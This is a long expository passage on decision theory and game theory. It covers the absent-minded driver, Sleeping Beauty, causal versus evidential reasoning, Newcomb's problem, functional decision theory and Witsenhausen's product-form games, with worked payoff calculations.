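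Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because two principles of rationality conflict. A person shouldn't abandon an optimal plan unless her information or tastes change, and she should always maximise her expected payoff given her beliefs. The driver's tastes are fixed and she already knew that she would reach an intersection, so the first principle requires her to keep to her plan.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that planning and acting involve different considerations, but find "no paradox or inconsistency". On their view, the driver at an intersection decides only what to do there. She can't also decide for the other intersection, where she isn't, although she knows that the same reasoning will apply at both. So she should hold her behaviour at the other one fixed. If it is to continue with probability 2/3, then:

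- Exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing now is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

She is indifferent, so she has no reason to depart from her plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same approach under the name "modified multiself" and proved that any optimal strategy passes its test. The driver must randomise to pass, however, because both pure strategies fail. A driver who plans to continue gains by exiting once, and a driver who plans to exit must be at the first intersection, where continuing once would take her home.

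A LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* asks why the driver needs a separate test at the intersection. She could carry out the plan she made at the bar, either by remembering it or by working it out again. This always gives the best plan, with or without randomising, and doesn't use the probability of being at the first intersection. The post's author concedes in the discussion that the approach is an unsatisfying account of what the driver should believe because it leaves out this probability.

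Itzhak Gilboa went furthest in dividing up the driver. In Gilboa's version there are two agents, either of whom is equally likely to face the first intersection, and each chooses without controlling the other. Their shared expected payoffs form an ordinary table:

| | Second agent exits | Second agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent exits** | 0 | 2 |
| **First agent continues** | 2 | 1 |

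If both continue with probability p, exiting earns 2p and continuing earns 2(1 − p) + p = 2 − p. These are equal at p = 2/3, and the expected payoff is 4/3, as in the driver's best plan. So a two-by-two table can represent this problem. But the table also has an equilibrium worth 2, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. The driver can't achieve this because she can't act differently at two places she can't tell apart. To represent her correctly, we have to add a rule from outside the table that both agents use the same strategy.

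Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that anybody would think of the drive home in Gilboa's terms. They also denied that the approach of Aumann and colleagues was the only correct one, asking what "mysterious psychic process" would lead a driver to treat a change now as a single event when she knows the identical situation may recur. In another version of the problem, the driver follows a program at each intersection and can replace it with one that uses a fixed probability from then on. This version stipulates that she controls her future actions, and she is again tempted to switch from 2/3 to 1/3. The disagreement is therefore about how far ahead the driver's decision can bind her, which the game tree does not show, although it does show what she can tell apart.

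### Causal and evidential selves

Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about what changing one action now implies for the others. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by its effects. Turning off here doesn't cause her to turn off elsewhere, so she considers changing this action while keeping the rest fixed. Under evidential decision theory, her action is also evidence about what she does in identical circumstances, so she assumes that she makes the same change at every visit to the information set. Ainslie uses evidential reasoning when he treats today's choice as a precedent, but he applies it to situations that are similar rather than indistinguishable.

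Each theory requires a different way of forming beliefs about where one is. The standard illustration is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to philosophers in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first waking. How likely should she think it is, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads? "Thirders" answer 1/3 and "halvers" answer 1/2.

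Tewolde and colleagues state general forms of both answers. Under generalised thirding, the probability of being at a point in an information set is the chance of reaching that point divided by the expected number of visits to the set. Beauty expects 1.5 awakenings, so the probability of heads is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. Under generalised double halving, the probability of being on a path is the chance of that path divided by the chance of visiting the set at least once. Beauty is certain to wake, so the probability of heads is 0.5/1 = 1/2. Piccione and Rubinstein had already defined both rules under other names, but did not settle which was right.

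Causal reasoning works with thirding and evidential reasoning works with double halving. Here is the probability of continuing that each combination recommends to the driver. (For the causal calculation, double halving divides a path's probability equally among the intersections on it.)

| | Generalised thirding | Double halving |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| **Evidential** | 0.53 | 0.67 |

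Only the matched pairs recover the optimal plan of 2/3. One commenter on the LessWrong post obtained 0.53 and then identified the error. A path through both intersections yields only one payoff, but the calculation counts that payoff at each intersection.

Suppose that at each awakening Beauty can accept a bet that pays 1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses 1 if it landed tails. A causal halver values the bet at 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 and accepts it every time. She loses 0.45 on average over the whole experiment, because after tails she wakes twice and loses each time. Piccione and Rubinstein used a similar bet to argue that halving exposes an agent to exploitation. But an evidential halver declines, because she reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at every awakening, and so she counts both losses. A causal thirder also declines. An evidential thirder is too cautious, because she assigns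 tails a probability of 2/3 and also counts its loss twice. If heads paid 3, accepting every time would gain 0.50 on average over the experiment, but she would value the bet at 3/3 − 4/3 = −0.33 and refuse.

A thirder's beliefs change on waking, which may seem odd because she was certain to wake. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann et al., 1997) gives a similar example, in which a self-driving car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections that its passenger can't distinguish. At the start, the chance of passing both is 1/4, but at an intersection the passenger puts it at 1/3. A ticket that costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both is therefore a bad buy at the start and a good one at an intersection. Buying at every intersection gains $5 on average, because the passenger holds two tickets whenever the car passes both. The ticket is as bad at the first intersection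 as it was at the start, and the expected gain at the second more than makes up for that loss, but the passenger can't choose to buy at only one of them without being able to tell them apart.

The two kinds of self also lead to different equilibria. A strategy is a causal equilibrium if an agent who uses thirding can't gain by changing a single action. It is an evidential equilibrium if an agent who uses double halving can't gain by changing what she does throughout an information set. Every optimal strategy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one, but neither converse holds. Suppose a driver earns 6 by continuing twice and exiting at the third opportunity, and nothing otherwise. Always exiting is a causal equilibrium, because if she continued once, she would exit at the next opportunity and still earn nothing. It isn't an evidential equilibrium, because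 continuing with probability 2/3 at every opportunity would give her an expected payoff of 6 × (2/3)² × 1/3 = 8/9.

If nobody is absentminded, the causal and evidential versions coincide. Both still allow the player who forgets her first choice to go left twice.

### Forgetful players against opponents

With one decision maker, all these equilibria exist, because an optimal strategy always exists. With opponents, existence is no longer certain. Lambert and colleagues put the absent-minded driver on the run from a policeman. He waits either at the first exit, with probability q, or on the highway beyond both exits. A camera at the second exit catches anyone who leaves there. The driver escapes, for a payoff of 1, if she takes the first exit while he is on the highway or passes both exits while he is at the first. If she continues with probability p, her expected payoff is

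p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This curve bends upwards as a function of p, or is straight when q = 0, so its highest point is at p = 0 or p = 1. She therefore does best with a pure strategy. But if she plays one, the policeman knows where to wait, and she then wants to switch. This is Matching Pennies for a player who can't usefully randomise, and it has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

The game does have a causal equilibrium. The policeman is indifferent when p² = 1 − p, which gives p ≈ 0.62, and the driver is indifferent about any single action when 2pq = 1 − q, which gives q ≈ 0.45. Her payoff is then about 0.38. If she could change her whole plan while he kept to his, always taking the first exit would earn her about 0.55. This is an equilibrium only because no single self can change the whole plan. Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this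 kind, including a version that is robust to small mistakes.

A game can lack a Nash equilibrium even when no player is absentminded. Tewolde and colleagues describe a penalty shooter who picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again before kicking. The shot works only if the two choices match. Neither the shooter nor the goalkeeper can favour one side in equilibrium. But if both randomise evenly, the shooter often picks different sides and averages 0, while always choosing the same side would earn 1. Allowing mixed strategies restores the equilibrium, because one coin toss before the game can fix both choices, but this gives the shooter a form of memory. In a version with an absentminded shooter, an evidential equilibrium exists only for some values of one payoff.

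In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass instead treat the player as a single agent. Their players commit to a strategy before the game starts, and the strategy must remain optimal even at points that play doesn't reach. Lambert and colleagues regard full planning and control over a single action as two extremes, with many intermediate cases in which a player can revise the plan at some points but not at others.

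### How hard it is to play well while forgetting

With perfect recall, a computer can find a lone player's best strategy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tree. Tewolde and colleagues show in their 2023 paper that without perfect recall the task is NP-hard, even for trees three moves deep with a single information set. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The task is this hard because a forgetful player's expected payoff is a polynomial in her probabilities, as the driver's was, and any polynomial can arise in this way. Finding the best strategy is therefore as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial over the allowed probabilities.

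Causal equilibria are easier to find. They are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points, where no slight change in the probabilities raises the payoff to first order. Gradient ascent can search for them, though it may stop well below the maximum payoff. Evidential equilibria require the best choice at each information set as a whole, with the choices at the other sets held fixed. They are the Nash equilibria of a game that has one player per information set, a common payoff, and probabilities as the strategies. This translates one forgetful agent exactly into a normal-form game, but the game has infinitely many strategies, and some of its equilibria are worse than the agent's best plan.

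The 2024 paper found that with several players, it is hard even to determine whether a Nash or evidential equilibrium exists. This would remain hard, in a standard sense, for a computer that could solve every NP problem instantly. Causal equilibria always exist, so the task is to find one, which is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game.

Much of the practical interest comes from poker. Poker programs solve a smaller game in which the player forgets unimportant details, a technique that contributed to the first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em. The forgetting in such games is usually mild. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains why counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving poker, doesn't extend much beyond these cases. At each information set, the method measures how much better each action would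 have done had the player been trying to reach that set. For an absentminded player, it isn't clear whether this means reaching it once or several times.

Other recent work rules out absentmindedness. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* does so by assuming that players always know how many moves have taken place. It models a team whose members can't communicate as one player who forgets what the other members knew. Under the same restriction, *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) shows that any loss of information can be recast as a player forgetting their own past actions, and identifies a new class of games that a computer can solve efficiently.

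*Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) puts the driver's problem in an economic setting. One player makes a series of offers to a respondent who can't tell which round it is and so accepts with the same probability each time. As in Aumann and colleagues' analysis, the respondent chooses the best current reply while holding its later replies fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein had written that only a model of an economic phenomenon could prove that imperfect recall is relevant to economics.

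They had also excluded any device that would help a player remember. In *Conditional Recall*, a player can choose, before acting, to take something that changes what she can tell apart later, and this choice is a move in the game tree.

Some kinds of forgetting don't fit into a tree with ordinary information sets. A driver might always recognise the first intersection but, at the second, be unsure which of the two she has reached. Because the confusion runs only one way, the intersections can't be sorted into information sets, which group points that look alike. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* shows that when information has this form, the best plan can fail Aumann and colleagues' test at the intersection, and an agent with more information can do worse than one with less.

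## Decisions that someone else has predicted

The absent-minded driver has to do the same thing at two intersections because she can't tell them apart. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a player's choice is instead linked to someone else's prediction of it. The player can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. Before she chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects her to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases.

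| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more, so taking both is dominant. But a player who takes one box has a 99% chance of finding the million in it, while a player who takes both has a 1% chance. Their expected payoffs are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
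- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The arithmetic is right in both arguments, but they differ on whether the columns are independent of the rows. If the box has the same chance of being full whatever the player does, taking both is worth $1,000 more, however large that chance is. The second calculation uses a chance of 99% in the top row and 1% in the bottom row. The table contains payoffs but no probabilities, so we can't tell from it which calculation to use.

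One-boxers point out that people who reason as they do end up rich. Lewis, a two-boxer, describes them in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* as convinced by statements like "if I take one box I will be a millionaire". He answers that the million is either already there or not, so nobody gets to choose whether to have it. Of 931 responses to a 2009 survey of philosophers, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

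### Causal and evidential expectations

The two calculations belong to causal and evidential decision theory. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) formalizes the difference. In both theories, the expected payoff of an action a is an average over the possible hidden states s of the world, where s might be the contents of the box. Evidential theory weights each state by P(s | a), its probability given that the agent takes action a. Causal theory weights it by P(s), its probability before the agent takes any action into account.

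*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) uses structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on its causes. An evidential theorist leaves the equations unchanged and averages the payoffs of the people who actually take one box. A causal theorist replaces the equation for the choice with "one box" for everybody and averages everyone's payoffs. If a player's character causes both her choice and the forecast, setting her choice in this way does not change the forecast.

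Newcomb's problem may seem to favour evidential decision theory, because people who follow it end up richer, so Everitt and colleagues also describe a case that favours causal decision theory. A parasite makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. You have the chance to pet a kitten. Petting it would be pleasant and can't give you the parasite, but people who pet kittens are more likely to have it. An evidential theorist therefore doesn't pet the kitten, even though this has no effect on whether she is infected.

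### The contents of the box as columns

The table above treats the contents of the box as a fact that the player doesn't know and can't influence. On that assumption, she should take both boxes.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that this is the right picture of any predictor we could build today. Suppose the players come from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in diet, religion, reading and perhaps in how they approach Newcomb's problem. A predictor with access to church membership lists or restaurant bills might be right 80% of the time. Evidential decision theory still favours taking one box, which has an expected payoff of $800,000, compared with $201,000 for taking both. But Neal thinks that if the player knew exactly how her background had influenced both her choice and the forecast, it would be clear that she should take both. Since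 this holds for every possible set of influences, it should also hold when she doesn't know which set is real.

John Pollock made a similar argument about a predictor that bases its forecast on a gene that inclines people towards one choice. A player who learned from a test which variant she had would take both boxes whatever the result, so she might as well take both without the test. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential theory, replies that her choice is evidence about what is in the box only before the test, so the rational choice can differ before and after it.

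This reply has an odd consequence if the player may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Everitt and colleagues point out that an evidential theorist will refuse to look, because she knows she would take both boxes once she had seen the contents. A causal theorist doesn't mind whether she looks, since she will take both boxes anyway.

The dispute could also arise because the problem is incompletely specified. Wolpert and Benford (2009), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, show that there is more than one way to factor the joint probability of the forecast and the choice, and that one of them yields the dominance argument. Neal objects that this factorization makes the forecast independent of the choice, which removes the predictor's skill from the problem. A two-boxer can accept that forecasts and choices usually match, but she has to deny that this gives her a reason to take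 only one box.

### The predictor as the second player

We can also treat the predictor as a player, with a payoff of 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. If the predictor moves without seeing the choice, the game has a single Nash equilibrium, in which the player takes both boxes and the predictor leaves the opaque one empty. If it moves after seeing the choice, its forecast will always be correct. By backward induction, the player then compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, and takes one. She is like Hume's first farmer with a neighbour who is sure to copy him. As in the one-column Cartesian frame for this problem, she controls the contents of the opaque box.

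If the predictor sees the choice and a slip then occurs one time in a hundred, the expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000. This tree therefore turns the evidential calculation into an ordinary causal one.

It does so by putting the forecast after the choice, which reverses the order in the story. The reversal alone may be harmless. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) allows the forecast to come before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Thompson's interchange also lets us swap two moves in a game tree if neither player sees what the other did. But in this tree the predictor does see the choice. Splitting the predictor's single information set into two changes the game, and a two-boxer will say that it turns Newcomb's problem into a different one.

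*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) defends the change by defining rationality differently. Under its definition, a player who takes one box and finds the million should reason that, if she had taken both, the predictor would have foreseen that too. Nash equilibrium instead holds the forecast fixed. The paper calls these "one-boxer" and "two-boxer" rationality, and says that the link between forecast and choice in one-boxer rationality does not depend on the direction of time. The second-player tree represents Newcomb's problem fairly if one accepts this link, but the tree gives no reason to accept it.

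### One choice at two points

A physical mechanism might supply such a reason. Suppose that the predictor forecasts the player's choice by simulating her in enough detail to reproduce her thoughts. She then deliberates in two places and cannot tell which one she is in. If she is in the simulation, her choice determines whether the predictor fills the box. Aaronson uses this argument in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* to explain how a decision can affect whether the box contains the million without causation backwards in time.

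In the game tree, the simulated choice comes first and the real one second, and both points belong to one information set. The payoffs to the real player are:

| | Real player takes one box | Real player takes both |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulation takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Simulation takes both** | $0 | $1,000 |

The top right cell is the most valuable, but to aim for it she would have to act differently at two points that she can't tell apart. If she doesn't randomise, she gets $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,000 by taking both, so the best plan is to take one box.

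A causal theorist who is deciding at one of these points can reach the same answer. If she has a one-half chance of being the simulation, then:

- If she is the simulation, taking one box instead of both gains the real player $1,000,000.
- If she is real, it loses her $1,000.
- On average it gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Taking one box is better if her chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

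This calculation assumes that the simulated player cares what the real one receives. The predictor will presumably switch her off soon after she decides, so she won't live to spend the money. If she doesn't care what the real player receives, only the case in which she is real matters to her, and a causal theorist again takes both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre and perhaps incoherent. A person changes from minute to minute, so somebody who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would have no reason to care about her own future self.

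It also assumes that a simulated person would be conscious. A player who knows she has experiences, and thinks simulations have none, can conclude that she is the real player. Neal would then treat the simulation like the church membership lists and take both boxes. So for Neal the right choice depends on how the predictor works. Taking both boxes is right if the forecast is based on broad categories, but only simulation could make forecasts almost perfect, at 99.99% accuracy for example. The usual figure of 99% falls between these cases, and the standard story doesn't include a mechanism.

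The absent-minded driver could do better by tossing a coin at each intersection. Here, a player who takes one box with probability p at each point expects $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when p = 1, so randomising doesn't help. But if the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, a single simulated choice to take both boxes no longer leaves the $1,000,000 box empty, so it helps to take both very occasionally. Neal calculates that the best probability of taking one box is then about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one. This gain is trivial, but it counts against treating the real and simulated players as one person who must always choose alike.

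### When causal reasoning recovers the best plan

Some predictors don't simulate people, and links between decisions can be more complex than copying. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask when an agent can adopt beliefs about where she is that make causal reasoning agree with the best strategy chosen in advance.

They model a predictor that is right 75% of the time as one that tosses a coin, simulates the player on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. We can model a predictor that is right 99% of the time as one that simulates the player with probability 0.98 and otherwise fills the box at random, since 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. The player then expects to make 1.98 choices, 0.98 of them as a simulation. Under thirding, the rule that gives the answer 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem, the player's chance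 of being the simulation is 0.98/1.98, or about 49.5%. The causal gain from taking one box is about $494,444. Multiplying this by the 1.98 expected choices gives $979,000, the difference between $990,000 and $11,000.

In general, other parts of the world may depend on the agent's strategy through some function. For each possible strategy, which may be randomised, the function gives the probability of each action by the predictor, a twin or anyone else whose behaviour is linked to the agent's. What Cooper and colleagues can prove depends on the shape of this function:

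- If it is a polynomial with no negative coefficients, one can reproduce it exactly with a finite number of simulations. The best advance strategies then pass the causal test, which means that an agent who expects to follow one can't gain by changing a single choice.
- If it is continuous, one can approximate it with more and more simulations. For each approximation, there is a strategy that passes the causal test, and these strategies approach the set of best ones.
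- If it is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope everywhere, no simulations are needed. A rule for beliefs that the paper calls "generalised generalised thirding" gives more weight to being someone whose behaviour responds more strongly to the agent's strategy. With this rule, every best advance strategy passes.
- If it can jump, there are problems in which no reasonable beliefs work. Here "reasonable" means that the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of her that might exist, thinks that her choice affects what that copy does, and gives no probability to situations that can't arise.

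These results also require each random choice to be independent of the others once everyone's strategies are fixed. Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption can't be dropped.

A strategy that passes the causal test may still be a poor one. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Theodora decides twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − 4p³/3. Theodora can achieve this probability by simulating Dorothea three times for each decision, then following the majority with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite otherwise. Since Theodora decides twice, there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

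Three strategies pass the causal test. Dorothea's best plan is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which has an expected payoff of about 2.19. Always defecting gives her about 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36 gives her about 1.68, the worst of all her strategies. As with the forgetful player who goes left twice, no single choice is a mistake given the others. The theorems show that causal reasoning needn't rule out the best plan, but an agent still needs some other way to find it.

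### Choosing a strategy in advance

In the fourth representation, the player chooses a strategy before the predictor makes its forecast. The rows of the table are now strategies, and each has a single expected payoff, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. Taking one box is therefore better under either theory, provided that the strategy influences the forecast and that the player will carry it out.

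A causal theorist's plan depends on when the prediction is made. If the predictor bases it on her DNA at birth, no strategy she adopts later can affect it, so she will plan to take both. Cooper and colleagues therefore define the best advance strategy in evidential terms, as the one whose players can expect to do best. Their theorems bring causal reasoning into line with this standard, which a causal theorist may not accept.

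Keeping to the plan is also a problem here, as it was for Nora, who paid in advance to bind herself. Everitt and colleagues let the player pay $300,000 for a contract under which she will owe $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Under the contract, taking both boxes leaves her $1,000 worse off than taking one, so even a causal theorist takes one. If the forecast is 99% accurate, she can then expect $990,000 − $300,000 = $690,000, instead of $11,000 without the contract. She therefore buys it if the forecast hasn't been made yet, but not afterwards. An evidential theorist never buys it, because she would take one box anyway.

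Evidential decision theory has two versions when an agent has more than one decision to make. She can treat only her next action as evidence about the world, or her whole future strategy. In Everitt and colleagues' example, she may pay a doctor to test for the cat parasite and remove it, and later she may or may not meet a kitten. If she uses her whole strategy, she knows from the start that she wouldn't pet a kitten, takes this as a sign that she is healthy, and sees no need for the doctor. If she uses only her next action, she doesn't count this evidence until a kitten appears, so she goes to the doctor.

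Causal decision theory has only one sequential version. Everitt and colleagues prove that fixing all of an agent's future actions by intervention predicts the same next observation as fixing only her next action, because an intervention carries no evidence about its causes. An evidential theorist does treat her actions as evidence about their causes, so it can matter whether we write her problem as a choice of strategy or as a series of choices, even when she remembers everything and her preferences never change.

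### Two prisoners as each other's predictors

Lewis argues that people already face Newcomb's problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though most will never meet Newcomb's predictor. Suppose you and I are in separate rooms. Each of us can take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other declines the $1,000. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. If we both decline, we get $1,000,000 each, and if we both take the money, we get $1,000 each. If only one of us takes it, that person gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

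Lewis turns Newcomb's problem into the Prisoner's Dilemma step by step. Nobody needs to predict the agent's choice, as long as the million dollars depends on a process that could be used to predict it. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in the same situation and watch what it does. Replicas can be better or worse, and the most easily available one is another person facing the same choice, who could be the other prisoner.

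Even an imperfect replica, such as a fellow prisoner, can be enough for evidential theory to favour declining the $1,000. The chance that the two choices match only has to exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, this threshold is 50.05%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between Row and Column, where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, r is 1/2 and the threshold is 75%.

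Lewis would take the $1,000 in both problems, however alike the prisoners are. Neal would also defect, but compares the dilemma to an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem. In this version, the contents of the box depend on what most people in some population choose, and nobody examines the player. Neal hopes the causal answer is easier to accept in this version.

*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) aims to make cooperation at least a rational possibility in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A Nash equilibrium treats the players' choices as independent. In Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, a random device picks a cell of the table and shows each player only their own move, and no player gains by choosing a different one. This still doesn't make cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player assigned "cooperate" gains 1 by defecting.

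In a dependency equilibrium, each player instead considers what the other is likely to do given each of their own actions. The expected payoff of an action is calculated from the other player's probabilities conditional on that action. A joint probability distribution over the cells of the table is a dependency equilibrium if every action that a player takes with positive probability has the highest such payoff for that player. Suppose, for example, that Row and Column both cooperate with probability 3/8, both defect with probability 3/8, and reach each of the other two cells with probability 1/8. Their choices then match three times out of four, which is exactly the 75% threshold. If Row cooperates, Column cooperates with probability 3/4, and Row expects 2 × 3/4 − 1 = 1/2. If Row defects, Column cooperates with probability 1/4, and Row expects 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. Neither action is better, so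 this distribution is a dependency equilibrium.

Both players cooperating with certainty is also an equilibrium under Spohn's definition, but we can't condition on defection if it never happens. The definition therefore uses a sequence of distributions that give every outcome positive probability and approach the equilibrium. Suppose mutual defection has a small probability ε, and each outcome in which only one player defects has the much smaller probability ε². A player who defects is then almost certain to meet defection. As ε shrinks, the expected payoff from defecting approaches 0, while the payoff from cooperating approaches 1.

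Every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection remains possible. Spohn's concept permits cooperation without predicting it.

Spohn had the idea 24 years before publishing it but put it aside as doubtful. One objection is that if Row's choice depends on Column's and Column's depends on Row's, there is a causal loop. Spohn answers that the two choices can have a common cause, because each player's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her action, and the two players' states of mind may be linked. Ordinary decision models leave these states out, so Spohn proposes "reflexive" models that include them. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* uses such models to argue that even causal theorists should take one box. On Spohn's view, a player who reasons her way to one box after the forecast reveals the view she already held. Neal finds this hard to reconcile with the fact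 that people reconsider and change their minds.

### Choosing the output of a function

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may be computed in several places. An agent asks what would happen if her decision theory gave each possible answer to her problem. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor would have foreseen either answer, so taking one box is better. Exact replicas in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate for the same reason. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* presents a forerunner of the theory as an extension of causal decision networks. This forerunner agrees with causal theory in Solomon's Problem, which resembles the case of the kitten, because having a parasite doesn't depend on what the function returns. According to the sympathetic diagnosis in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary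 Environment* (2020), causal theory goes wrong because a causal theorist cuts the link between her action and the disposition that produced it. She therefore treats similar agents as independent of her, as one does when looking for a Nash equilibrium. In the simulation account, the player affects either the forecast or the real choice, depending on where she is, whereas in functional decision theory a single output determines both.

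The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper on the theory for a journal and published the objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under the theory, they should not pay, because people who don't pay are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz finds this absurd for someone who is already being blackmailed, but concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. In another example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. Under the theory, he should have children and be miserable, because he might not exist if the theory recommended against having them. Followers of the theory do worse here than causal theorists would, but in general which theory does better depends on the environment and on how one measures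 success. Schwarz would instead build agents that resist blackmail and cooperate with each other by giving causal reasoners some pride and concern for others.

Schwarz also doubts that the theory is well defined. If the function in fact returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "both boxes" is supposing a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows, including that the box is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no account of how to reason from such suppositions. Garrabrant had the same problem with the AI that hadn't yet worked out whether a number was prime.

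## When information runs in a loop

Suppose the player in Newcomb's problem can see into both boxes before she chooses. Her choice can then depend on the prediction, and the prediction depends on her choice. A game tree can't show both dependencies, because somebody has to move first. In 1971 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a model that doesn't require anyone to move first. The modeller specifies what each agent can do and what each agent knows, and an order of moves exists only if this information allows one.

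### Information before order

An agent in this model acts exactly once. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2022) adapted the model to games by grouping agents into players and giving each player preferences. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (Buchholtzer and De Lara, 2025) uses such a game to study electricity pricing. A supplier sets its prices at the start of the year, and a customer decides every day how much power to use, so the supplier has one agent and the customer has 365.

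A configuration is a complete record of a game, with one action for every agent and a state of Nature, which covers everything that no agent chooses, such as the weather. An agent's information sorts the configurations into groups, and when the agent acts, it can't tell apart configurations in the same group. A strategy picks one action for each group. These definitions allow an agent to know the future, because configurations include the actions of agents who may not have acted yet, and even the agent's own action.

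For Hume's farmers there are four configurations, CC, CD, DC and DD, with the first farmer's action written first. The first farmer's information puts all four in one group. The second farmer's information separates {CC, CD} from {DC, DD}, because the second farmer knows whether the first has helped. The definitions don't mention time, but only one order makes sense. If the second farmer acted first, they would know a decision the first farmer had yet to make. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*, write of leaders and followers in general that "it is the information structure that reveals the time arrow". In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player knows anything about the other's action, so either could go first. A game in product form can leave their order open, while a tree has to put one of them first arbitrarily.

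To find out what happens in a game, we solve a set of equations. Write u for the list of everyone's actions, u_a for agent a's action, λ_a for agent a's strategy and ω for the state of Nature. For every agent,

u_a = λ_a(ω, u).

These are called the closed-loop equations. For the farmers, they are u₁ = λ₁ and u₂ = λ₂(u₁), where λ₁ is a constant because the first farmer knows nothing. Substituting the first equation into the second always gives a single solution, just as following the branches of a tree does. But if each farmer knows what the other does, the equations become u₁ = λ₁(u₂) and u₂ = λ₂(u₁). These have no solution if one farmer copies the other while the other does the opposite, and two solutions if both copy.

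A game is playable if the equations have exactly one solution for every combination of strategies and every state of Nature. Witsenhausen called this property "solvable". Equivalently, the strategies define a function that takes a list of actions and returns everyone's responses to it, and this function must always have exactly one fixed point. The condition is demanding because a single combination of strategies without a unique solution makes the whole game unplayable, even if no sensible player would choose those strategies.

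### Knowing one's own act

In a playable game, an agent's information can't depend on the agent's own action. Witsenhausen stated this without proof, and Heymann and colleagues proved it. Suppose an agent can tell apart two configurations that differ only in its own action, which is x in one and y in the other. Suppose also that all the other agents ignore their information and always act as they do in these two configurations. If the agent's strategy is to do x when its information fits the configuration with x, and y otherwise, then both configurations solve the equations, so the game isn't playable. If its strategy is instead to do y when its information fits the configuration with x, and x otherwise, there is no solution.

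Self-information is information that depends on one's own act. Heymann and colleagues treat its absence as the minimum a model needs to avoid paradoxes, but that alone isn't enough. When each farmer knows what the other does, neither has self-information, but the game still isn't playable.

In a playable game, nothing that varies with an agent's action can be an input to that action. This restriction is relevant to the agent in Garrabrant's *Time in Cartesian Frames* that receives a proof about its own action.

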